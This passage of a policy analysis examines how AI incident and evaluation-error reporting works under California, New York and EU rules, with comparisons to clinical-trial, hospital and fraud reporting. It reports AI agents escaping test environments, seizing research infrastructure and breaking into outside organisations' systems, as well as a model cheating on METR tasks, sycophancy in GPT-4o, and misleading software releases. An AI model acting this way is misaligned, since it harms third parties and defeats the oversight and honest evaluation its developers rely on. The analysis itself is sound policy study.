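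Anthropic's three cases are further from the threshold. Nobody was hurt, the known losses were small, and Anthropic found no sign that Claude had deliberately tried to escape or was pursuing a goal of its own. In one case Claude did mislead outsiders by releasing software that was not what it appeared to be, but SB 53 counts only deception of the developer, so deceiving outsiders does not by itself create a critical safety incident. Mission Local reports that the law did not cover the Anthropic, Meta or German website incidents either.

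### New York's definition and the European one

New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force, and it would not have changed the outcome much because it shares California's definition. Arnold and Llerena note that Illinois also uses this definition. The broader definition that New York abandoned might have covered the Hugging Face breach, because that definition did not always require actual harm.

New York's shorter deadline could still matter if a similar incident met the deception test. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July. California would have given it until 4 August to report, while New York's 72-hour limit could have expired on 23 July. The company might have argued that it had no reason to suspect deception until someone read the transcripts closely.

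The EU's definition of a serious incident requires harm but not deception. The breaches did not kill anyone or damage anyone's health, and Hugging Face is probably not critical infrastructure, so they could qualify only through serious harm to property or violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection law. The harm to property seems modest. Lindsay told California legislators that OpenAI had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data. Anthropic's most serious case might fit the definition more easily if the several hundred rows of live data included information about people in Europe.

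Access to Hugging Face's live systems and private code more easily fits the Code of Practice's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, but OpenAI could rely on the Act's narrower definition instead.

The Act's exemption for research and testing arguably covers OpenAI's research prototype, which was never meant for customers. It less clearly covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, although OpenAI was testing it with fewer safeguards than the customer version had. METR's evidence suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, so a regulator that could consider only that model would be examining a small part of the breach.

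Commission officials say both companies told the Commission about the incidents before the public knew. If OpenAI did so by 21 July, it was well within the Code's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches. Anthropic identified its incidents on 24 July and made them public on 30 July, so it either met the deadline or missed it by a day. It is unclear whether either company sent a formal serious-incident report or simply informed the officials. The Commission has publicly confirmed only one formal report, OpenAI's on DseWiki.

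No report to Cal OES is publicly known. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the breach, but did not identify them. Snow's testimony shows only what Cal OES thought the law required. OpenAI could have filed a report voluntarily, and the public would not necessarily know, because SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential.

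### Disclosure and detection

The case for voluntary disclosure is stronger than the companies' critics tend to admit. OpenAI announced its role one day after discovering it. Its technical report includes embarrassing facts, including that staff did not act on an alert and that the company restarted tests too soon. In July, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that outsiders needed answered, such as how OpenAI had detected the breach and whether it had seen similar incidents before. OpenAI had answered both by the end of August. A report under SB 53 would have needed little more than a date and a short description, and Cal OES would have kept it confidential.

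Anthropic's disclosure is even better evidence. The victims it contacted had not noticed the break-ins, and no law clearly required it to tell the public. It could probably have fixed the test environment and warned the three organisations without publishing anything. Instead, it released its findings within a week and urged other developers to search their own records.

OpenAI had less choice about whether to disclose. Hugging Face's own investigation had found an internet address belonging to OpenAI, so Hugging Face might well have traced the attack to OpenAI without help. A company in that position gains a good deal by speaking first. OpenAI's behaviour before 16 July is a better test of its willingness to disclose. Its staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission in May and had found agents in control of internal systems on 5 July. The company did not tell the public about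 either incident until August, after the breach had forced it to investigate.

The companies were also slow to look for problems. Anthropic had held the transcripts of its earliest incidents since April, and found the problem on the first day it searched. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that OpenAI had seen red flags and seemed to have continued "business as usual". KQED asked how often models had gone rogue at companies that decided not to mention it. Other companies may never have checked. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI firms to disclose such attacks. Later that month, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing.

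On this evidence, voluntary disclosure worked fairly well once a developer knew its agents had broken into someone else's systems, but it did much less to make developers discover the break-ins. A duty to report incidents has the same weakness. Even if SB 53 had covered every intrusion, Anthropic would have had until 8 August to report what it found on 24 July, and it had already published on 30 July.

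A broader duty to report any serious loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, would have mattered more for the events before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken over part of its research infrastructure. Under a 15-day deadline like California's, its report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. A 72-hour deadline like New York's would have required the report by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have left a state office very little time to read the report, understand it and ask the company to stop its tests. If OpenAI had been required to report what its staff saw in late May, even the 15-day deadline would have given officials about a month before the break-in.

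## Measurement errors that developers and testers published without being required to

A wrong test score leaves no trace outside the company that produced it, unlike the breach that Hugging Face announced after finding an intruder in its systems. The public therefore usually learns of a wrong score only if the developer or its testers choose to publish it. Since 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and METR have all disclosed errors in their own measurements or doubts about them, some as small as a tenth of a percentage point. In the largest case, METR's estimates for a single model differed by a factor of more than 20.

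### An update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began sending ChatGPT users an update to its GPT-4o model. The new version was excessively agreeable, a fault that developers call sycophancy. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

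Users could see the flattery but not why OpenAI's tests had missed it. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which the company published on 2 May 2025, explained why. The update had generally done well on automated tests of its behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

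The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before release. Some said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against favourable numbers and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The trial with users was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and it thinks this signal probably favoured agreeable replies. It then judged the new model partly by whether users liked it, and a model that has learned to please people will tend to do well on that test.

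OpenAI gave no figure for how much more sycophantic the model had become, so outsiders cannot tell how large the error was. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch, and it admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. OpenAI writes system cards for big launches, so an update like this one could reach hundreds of millions of people without any public account of how it was tested.

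### Coding tests that rejected correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. For each one, the model receives the code and a description of a fault, and passes if its fix satisfies tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and explained in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) that the ability to complete such tasks was a key part of the Medium risk level for autonomy in its Preparedness Framework.

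OpenAI had already tried to remove faulty problems from an older benchmark. Three engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Eighteen months later, on 23 February 2026, OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that many of the 500 were faulty too. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

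In 49 of the 82 problems, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name not given in the problem description, so a model that fixed the fault but chose another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were the hardest for models. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, which is a minimum because the other 362 did not go through the same audit.

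These faults lowered models' scores, but memorization of the benchmark's public problems and solutions raised them. OpenAI found that models from three companies could reproduce parts of this material from memory. Its own GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 from memory, they added 6.2 points to its score, about as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months.

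OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro, which it then audited as well. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it reported that a review by AI agents and a researcher found that 200 of the 731 public problems were broken, while a separate review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

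The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 problems, but by OpenAI's counts only 482 to 531 were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes, which probably explains some of those passes.

OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to retire SWE-bench Verified, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 led GPT-5.2 on it by 80.9% to 80.0%. But OpenAI admitted its own mistake when it withdrew its advice on SWE-bench Pro. It also acknowledged that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases, which are developers' arguments that a model is safe enough to release.

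Other developers had used the benchmark in such arguments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published earlier in February, lists a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified among the tests of whether the model could automate AI research. Wrongly rejected fixes could have made the model look safer than it was, but they probably had little effect on Anthropic's conclusion, because the company relied mainly on its staff's impressions of the model. The card's change log, with entries up to 6 March, does not mention OpenAI's audit.

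### Three estimates for one model

On 26 June 2026, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks, the longest of which take a person about a day.

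GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. METR's estimate depended heavily on how it scored these attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
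|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the middle range is so wide. The 270-hour figure is also far longer than any task in the test.

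METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment about risk on the general trend in AI and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, the company it was evaluating.

METR published the problem along with the result, so the error never went uncorrected. If it had followed its usual method and published only the 11.3 hours, it would have reported its result accurately, but readers would have concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, a comparison Transformer makes, without knowing how little the number meant.

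OpenAI made this easier by giving METR access to the model's unedited written reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR understood this review to be a check for confidential information, and changed none of its conclusions. Still, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

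METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected cheating and concealment by its models and had shared the incidents. A day later, OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym run continue despite an alert. METR could judge OpenAI's monitoring only by the incidents OpenAI had chosen to share.

### Errors that developers admitted in system cards

Anthropic has admitted an error that affects how well anyone can test its models for deception. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers read this text, called the chain of thought, for signs that a model intends to misbehave. This works best if training never rewards or penalises the reasoning itself, because otherwise the model may learn to write reasoning that looks innocent.

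Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the chain of thought to the system that scored the model in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic disclosed the error in a risk report on the model. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both released in February 2026. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview in April, so the error probably went unnoticed for at least two months.

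Anthropic had already reported a smaller error of this kind, affecting less than 0.01% of samples, in the system card for Opus 4.6. Redwood argues that this error should have led Anthropic to check its training more widely, and thinks that inspecting 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger one. If 8% of samples are affected, the chance that 100 random samples include at least one of them is over 99.9%. For the smaller error, the chance is below 1%. To recognize the error, the inspector would also have to know that the scoring system was not supposed to see the reasoning.

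Nobody has measured how much the larger error distorted Anthropic's evaluations. Redwood thinks the error reduces confidence in the chain of thought as evidence, but notes that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on that evidence. Redwood praised Anthropic for disclosing the error and OpenAI for apparently avoiding it, but OpenAI has reported accidentally grading its own models' reasoning. Redwood judged in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that OpenAI's follow-up tests removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

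Most of the other corrections are small. Anthropic puts a dated change log at the front of its system cards, and on 6 March 2026 it lowered several scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. Better software for detecting cheating had shown that the models reached some answers by unintended routes. The best score for a single Opus 4.6 agent fell from 83.97% to 83.73%, about a month after the card appeared. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 4.6, the equivalent score fell from 74.72% to 74.01% after 17 days. Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup for each model, so other published scores may contain the same error.

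Some corrections change how readers should interpret a result even if they barely change a number. In November 2025, Anthropic acknowledged in the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had "incorrectly reported" which puzzles the model had trained on. The training data included public test questions from ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark, and the original chart showed scores on the public test set. Anthropic replaced the chart with results from questions the model had not trained on. In June 2026, six days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, it changed "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in the document. Tokens are the units of text a model processes, and a larger budget lets it work for longer. Readers of the original version would have thought the model achieved its result under a tighter limit.

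One day after Anthropic published the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, it corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of the group's report. It also removed a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model.

### What the laws would have required

Neither SB 53, the RAISE Act nor the EU Code would clearly have required a public correction of any of these errors. In the table, each instrument is treated as if it had applied at the time and covered the developer.

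| Error | California and New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| No sycophancy test for GPT-4o | No duty, because the required summaries cover only catastrophic risk | An update to the AI Office only if the fault undermined the case for accepting a systemic risk |
| Faulty coding benchmarks | No clear duty to correct an old score | An update if a developer's Model Report depended on the score |
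| Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol | A summary of METR's role, and of the results if they formed part of the risk assessment | The AI Office receives METR's report with the Model Report |
| Reasoning exposed during training | No clear duty | An update if the developer relied on reading the reasoning |
| Small corrections to benchmark scores | No clear duty | Probably none |

The GPT-4o case is the furthest from what California and New York regulate. Even if OpenAI had needed to publish a transparency report on the update, it could have left sycophancy out. The expert testers who doubted the update would have had little whistleblower protection in either state, because a feeling that a model is slightly off is weak evidence of a danger or a violation.

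If a developer in OpenAI's position summarised METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol in one sentence, citing 11.3 hours and leaving out the other two estimates, the Attorney General could argue that the statement was misleading, since METR itself did not trust the number. The ban on misleading statements would limit what the developer could claim, but it would not require the developer to publish all three estimates. METR has no reporting duties because it tests frontier models and does not develop them.

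Under the EU Code, the grounds for updating a Model Report can come from a competitor, so OpenAI's SWE-bench audit could oblige another developer to re-examine its own results. Anthropic could reply that its case for Opus 4.6 still holds because it relied mainly on its staff's judgment of the model. A developer that puts less weight on a test therefore has to tell the AI Office less often that the test was wrong.

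Updates under the Code are confidential, so the public learned more from what OpenAI, Anthropic and METR published voluntarily than it would have from any of these duties.

### Whether liability discourages candour

Laws that punish false statements might make voluntary admissions rarer. A correction can give a prosecutor much of the evidence needed for a case, because it establishes that the earlier statement was wrong and may show when the company found out. An explanation of how the error happened may also show that a simple check would have caught it.

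OpenAI's account of GPT-4o shows how admitting an error could expose a company to legal risk. The company wrote that testers had doubts, that it overrode them, and that this was a mistake. If it wrote the same about a test for biological weapons after publishing a reassuring result, California's Attorney General could quote the admission to argue that publishing the result had been unreasonable. A cautious lawyer would cut those sentences, although they are the most useful ones for other developers. The lawyer might also advise against rerunning old tests, since the company could find errors it would then have to decide whether to admit.

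The lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach may strengthen this advice. Attorney General Bonta sued less than three months after OpenAI conceded that it could have responded sooner. He did not need that admission to know about the breach, but lawyers at other companies will probably notice that the admission came before the lawsuit.

Supporters of the laws can reply that SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, and that a prompt correction is good evidence of good faith. Hiding an error is also risky because employees can report it. A developer can tell a regulator about some problems confidentially, without admitting them to competitors or people who might sue.

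This reply is stronger in the EU than in California. The good-faith exception protects a developer that made an understandable mistake, but a candid explanation may show that the mistake was careless. The EU also lets a developer report a wrong score in confidence, through an updated Model Report, while California has no confidential channel meant for this. However, SB 53's penalties are small for these companies, so their lawyers may worry more about private lawsuits and bad publicity.

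System cards published since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 do not obviously disclose less than earlier ones. In the card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model "under time pressure" to debug the software that tested it. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation in this way, although it did not think Opus 4.6 had done so. It also conceded that dangerous abilities were becoming harder to rule out. To judge whether the model could automate the work of Anthropic's junior researchers, the company relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could.

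These admissions drew criticism from the analyst Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi. His *Claude Opus 4.6* objected that Anthropic had acknowledged its tests were too easy and then proceeded "on the basis of vibes". He could make this criticism only because Anthropic had supplied the evidence. The company remained fairly open in its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It had tested the models under the Frontier Compliance Framework that it wrote to satisfy SB 53, and it still described its judgment about novel biological and chemical weapons as much less clear than for earlier models.

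OpenAI's practice is harder to interpret. In the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), it acknowledged that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts of how often GPT-5.5 would produce forbidden content, because it had since changed its method. It also described its results on jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) as interim and "directional rather than definitive". Such caveats help OpenAI's lawyers as well as its readers, because a court would find it harder to call a provisional result false.

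Other signs suggest that companies are cautious about what they disclose. OpenAI's legal staff reviewed METR's post, and Anthropic promises much less in its compliance framework than in its voluntary policy. Neither fact proves that SB 53 has made companies less candid. Companies had reasons to protect confidential information before the law existed, and Anthropic was already publishing change logs in 2025.

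It is also impossible to count the errors that companies found but did not publish. The published ones mostly involve small changes in scores, benchmarks that the whole industry used, or mistakes in training. No published correction moved a released model's score over a threshold for dangerous capabilities, as in the invented biology example. Perhaps no developer has made that mistake, or none has wanted to publish it. California does not appear to have used a system-card correction against a developer yet, so the companies' lawyers have had little reason to block small corrections.

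## What compulsory reporting has brought to light in medicine and finance

Medicine and finance have had reporting duties for much longer than the AI industry, and researchers in those fields have compared what organisations reported with what happened. The best evidence concerns clinical trial results, harm to hospital patients, and corporate fraud. In each case, a large share of the unwelcome facts went unreported despite the duties, though for different reasons.

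### Clinical trials and a deadline without fines

A 2007 US law requires sponsors, the organisations that start and control clinical trials, to post the results of certain trials on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov. Results are due within a year of the last measurement of the trial's main outcome. People disagreed about which trials the law covered until new rules settled the question in 2017. Those rules also allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, to fine a sponsor about $10,000 a day for each overdue trial.

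In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (*Lancet*, 2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre measured how often sponsors obeyed this requirement. They wrote software to search the whole register for trials whose results were due, and found 4,209 as of 16 September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9%), late for 964, and not at all for 1,523 (36.2%). The median trial took 424 days to report, 59 more than the law allows. The share reported on time had stopped improving in July 2018 and was lowest for the US government's own trials, at 31.4%.

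The reporting requirement still brought many trial results to light. Sponsors posted many of them just before the deadline, which suggests that the deadline influenced them. Earlier research had found that the register is often the only place where a trial's results appear. There was no comparison group, so nobody can say how many of these results would have stayed hidden without the requirement. Older audits found lower rates of reporting, but they mistakenly included trials that the law did not cover.

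DeVito and colleagues measured whether results had been posted to the register, not whether they were correct. A sponsor that posted a wrong figure on day 364 would count as compliant, much as the developer in the invented biology example would have met SB 53's deadline with its faulty 30% figure.

Researchers found no fine or other enforcement action by the FDA over missing trial results, and estimated that it could have collected more than $4 billion in fines. The agency told them in 2018 that it aimed for voluntary compliance. Lack of enforcement is a plausible reason for the missing results, but it can't be the only one, because companies faced the same regulator as universities and had about three times the odds of reporting on time. The sponsors with the most trials had almost 12 times the odds of those with the fewest.

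The FDA has since become a little more active. On 30 March 2026 it wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results (FDA, 2026). According to the law firm King & Spalding (2026), 29.6% of the trials the agency analysed had no results, but the agency did not disclose which years it had examined, so the figure may not be an improvement on 2019. The letters again asked for voluntary compliance. By then the FDA had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and 8 formal notices since 2021 (FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*). It had also refused a petition to start imposing fines, though it agreed to publish its preliminary warnings (Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*).

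The maximum fine is now $15,107 a day, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. A sponsor 67 days late could owe more than SB 53's maximum of $1 million for a violation. The threat of these fines did not produce good compliance while the regulator declined to impose them, which is a reason to watch the California Attorney General's enforcement of SB 53 more closely than the size of its penalties.

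The trial figures are probably too pessimistic a guide to AI in one respect. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they are large, experienced and closely watched, so a missing model card is unlikely to go unnoticed for years among thousands of others. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, outsiders could see that it was missing. A test left out of a published card could easily go unnoticed, however, and medicine has an advantage there because of its trial register.

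### Whether AI tests have anything like a registered protocol

DeVito and colleagues could identify missing results because sponsors had already registered the trials, along with their main outcomes and completion dates. Anyone can use the register to see when a sponsor has posted no results, or compare posted results with the original entry to see whether the sponsor quietly replaced a disappointing outcome with a better one.

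AI developers have no such register, and none of the three instruments requires them to publish a list of planned tests before testing a model. Suppose the biology developer runs its test with three different prompts, scores 30%, 45% and 58%, and publishes only the 30%. This might well be legally misleading, but an outsider would have no way to notice it.

The nearest equivalent is the frontier AI framework, which works like a protocol when it names a test and a limit. Outsiders used frameworks this way in the disputes over xAI's MASK score and GPT-5.3-Codex. But a framework covers all of a company's models and may not name any tests. It also sets no deadline for finishing a particular test, so outsiders can't tell when a result is overdue.

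AI tests could be registered in advance. Before testing began, a developer would file the tests it planned, the number of attempts and the threshold, and it would later account for each test in the system card. This would expose omitted tests and stop a developer from secretly changing a threshold after a bad result. It would not expose the software fault in the biology example, because the developer could follow its protocol exactly and still publish 30%.

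Fixing the protocol in advance could weaken elicitation, because testers adjust their methods as they learn how a model behaves. A register could keep most of the benefit of a fixed protocol by allowing changes that are dated and explained. Developers might object that a public list of weapons tests would help people who want to build weapons, but they could file that part confidentially.

Even in medicine, trial registration is incomplete. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017 and found that researchers had registered only 64% of them in advance. Readers can't check the results of the rest against a record made before the trial began.

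### Hospitals that did not see the harm

Hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, must "track medical errors and adverse patient events", analyse the causes and act to prevent more. The federal rules do not define which events count. Hospitals do most of this work internally, although separate federal and state rules require them to report some kinds of harm to the authorities.

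The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services has twice checked how much patient harm hospitals' own reporting systems pick up. For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, published in January 2012, investigators took the harm that a review of medical records had found among a national sample of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008, and asked the hospitals for any incident reports on the same events. All 189 hospitals had a reporting system, but these captured only an estimated 14% of the harm.

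Hospital administrators said that staff had not thought 61% of the events were reportable, and that another 25% were of a kind staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Administrators have an incentive to blame misunderstanding rather than concealment, but their explanations suggest that most of the harm went unreported because staff didn't recognise it as reportable. Reporting also led to few changes. HHS OIG found that hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 events that staff had reported and changed their policies after 5.

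The office repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, again attributes the missed events to narrow definitions of harm. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives detailed figures for 266 events at 154 hospitals.

| What happened to the harm | Number or share |
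|---|---|
| The hospital missed it | 49% of 266 events |
| Unclear whether the hospital captured it | 16% of 266 events |
| The hospital captured it | 94 events (35%) |
| The hospital investigated it | 17 of the 48 captured events with enough information |
| The investigation led to an improvement | 11 of those 17 |

The rise from 14% to 35% is not a reliable measure of progress, because the later study also counted harm that hospitals had detected through other surveillance, such as real-time patient monitoring. In *Adverse Events*, the HHS inspector general considers the results similar to those of more than a decade earlier. Both studies also counted harm from medical care whether or not anyone made a mistake, so not all of the missing events are hidden errors.

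Incident reports were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm. That is a bad sign for laws that require incident reports only for the most serious events, as SB 53 mostly does, because they assume such events will be obvious.

Hospitals reported even fewer events to the authorities. *Few adverse events reported to state systems* describes an earlier finding by the inspector general that about 12% of harm events met state reporting rules but hospitals reported only 1%, mostly because they had not identified the events. The later study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that of the 94 events hospitals had captured, 15 had to be reported to federal or state authorities, but hospitals reported only 5. Fifteen events is a small sample, but it shows that some hospitals failed to report even harm they had recorded.

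Hospitals said they had not investigated some cases because the harm was a known risk of the treatment and therefore expected. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake when they let ExploitGym keep running after the alert of 27 June, perhaps because they expected agents in a hacking test to hack. A stricter duty to report would not have helped in either case unless it also changed what staff thought was worth investigating.

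Inspectors could push organisations to look harder for problems, but hospital inspectors mostly did not. In 2012, hospital accreditors told HHS OIG that they looked at how a hospital used its incident data, but examined how it collected the data only if they saw signs of trouble. In 2025, HHS OIG recommended that the Medicare agency make its surveyors prioritise holding hospitals accountable for harm. The recommendation was closed that November, and HHS OIG lists it as unimplemented.

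The United States also has organisations that collect harm reports from many hospitals, analyse them together and send back advice. Cal OES's annual summary of AI incidents will take a similar approach. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) concluded that the hospital programme had fallen short in helping hospitals learn from harm on a national scale.

### Whether outsiders can review the records of an AI test

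The hospital studies were possible because hospitals keep patient records whether or not anyone files an incident report. The inspector general could choose the patients and find the harm independently before asking what the hospital had noticed. A study that started from the hospitals' incident reports would have missed most of the harm.

AI evaluations produce a record that is in some ways better than a medical record, which contains only what staff thought to note down. A transcript contains everything the model wrote during the test, including, in the biology example, all the answers that stop mid-sentence. An outsider can also repeat an AI test if the developer supplies the same model version and settings, which is impossible with a hospital stay.

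AI has no outside reviewer with the right to choose which records to read, and California does not give officials that right. METR read the transcripts of OpenAI's agents only at OpenAI's invitation. Anthropic searched its own past test runs and found three break-ins that nobody had reported. The hospital studies would lead one to expect such a result, but this was a company reviewing itself.

The EU comes closest, since signatories to its Code of Practice must send random samples to the AI Office. But the developer draws the samples, and only from evaluations in its Model Report. An inspector working like HHS OIG would start from the computer logs of everything the developer ran, then check which tests appear in the report.

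Such a review could also estimate the share of AI evaluations that are flawed, which nobody knows. If inspectors picked 100 evaluations at random and found serious faults in 10, the true share would probably lie between about 5% and 17%. They would first have to agree on what counts as a serious fault. A cut-off answer is easy to recognise, but weak elicitation may be invisible in a transcript, because the transcript shows what the model did with the prompt it got, not what it could have done with a better one. Hospital reviewers also have to decide what counts as harm, but medicine has had much longer to work on its definitions.

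### Who exposed corporate fraud

Some problems come to light only when someone who knows about them speaks up. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied who these people are in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010). US companies that sell shares to the public must have their accounts audited every year, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices their disclosures. If these duties worked as intended, auditors and the SEC should have caught most frauds.

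The researchers used shareholder lawsuits to identify 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They left out suits that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, and read roughly 800 news articles on each remaining case to work out who had first exposed it. Someone other than the company's management had done so in 152 cases.

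| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| The media | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Auditors and the SEC together found fewer than one in five of the frauds. Employees found the most. Dyck and colleagues attribute this partly to access, because staff come across fraud in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to search for it.

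Employees who spoke up also suffered for it. Of those who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Many stayed anonymous (the paper gives both 37% and 45%). These figures may understate the harm, because the employees who expected the worst presumably kept quiet and so are not in the data.

Money seems to have encouraged employees to report fraud. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. This matters most in industries that sell a lot to the government, such as healthcare, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% elsewhere. The gap remained after adjusting for regulation and the number of management layers in companies. Healthcare also did not have more frivolous lawsuits, which is evidence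 against the concern that rewards mostly attract false claims. But the percentages imply only about 20 healthcare cases, so a few different outcomes would have changed the result considerably.

The study detected no effect from protecting whistleblowers without rewarding them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the collapse of Enron, protected whistleblowers and required listed companies to set up a confidential channel for staff concerns about company accounts. The data end in 2004, so employees had little time to learn about the law and the researchers had few cases to examine. The finding does not show that protection is useless, but it should lower expectations for SB 53, which relies on a very similar combination of protection and a confidential channel.

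The study covers only frauds that came to light, and nobody knows how many stayed hidden or how many a careful board stopped early. Nearly all the cases settled without an admission of guilt, so some may have been negligence or honest error. Employees may also have exposed more cases than the table shows, because the researchers could not rule out that an employee had secretly tipped off a journalist.

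### What people inside AI companies have to gain and lose

Staff at AI companies, like those at the firms in the fraud study, hold information that outsiders lack and risk their careers by sharing it. Most of the people who described OpenAI's rushed tests to newspapers withheld their names. The comparison fails when nobody inside the company knows about the flaw. At least one person normally knows about a fraud, but everyone at the biology developer believed the 30% figure on the day of release, so no reward or protection could have produced a whistleblower until somebody read the transcripts.

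SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward. A 15% to 30% share of its $1 million maximum penalty would be only $150,000 to $300,000, while a departing OpenAI employee's equity was, according to Vox, probably worth millions. The three employees in the fraud study whose False Claims Act cases had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. A reward large enough to matter would need much bigger penalties or another source of money. It might also tempt an engineer to save a fault for the authorities instead of telling a colleague who could fix it the same day.

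Outsiders have less information and less incentive to find faults in AI reports than in financial ones. An analyst or short seller can examine a company's audited accounts in detail and profit from finding a fault. A system card contains mostly summary figures, and outsiders have no obvious way to profit from showing that a biology score is wrong, unless a competitor takes an interest.

Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors when someone else exposed the fraud. Dyck and colleagues found no significant evidence that the auditors who exposed fraud won more new business to make up for the loss. An outside testing firm that contradicts an AI developer's published score faces the same risk, and SB 53 does nothing to reduce it.

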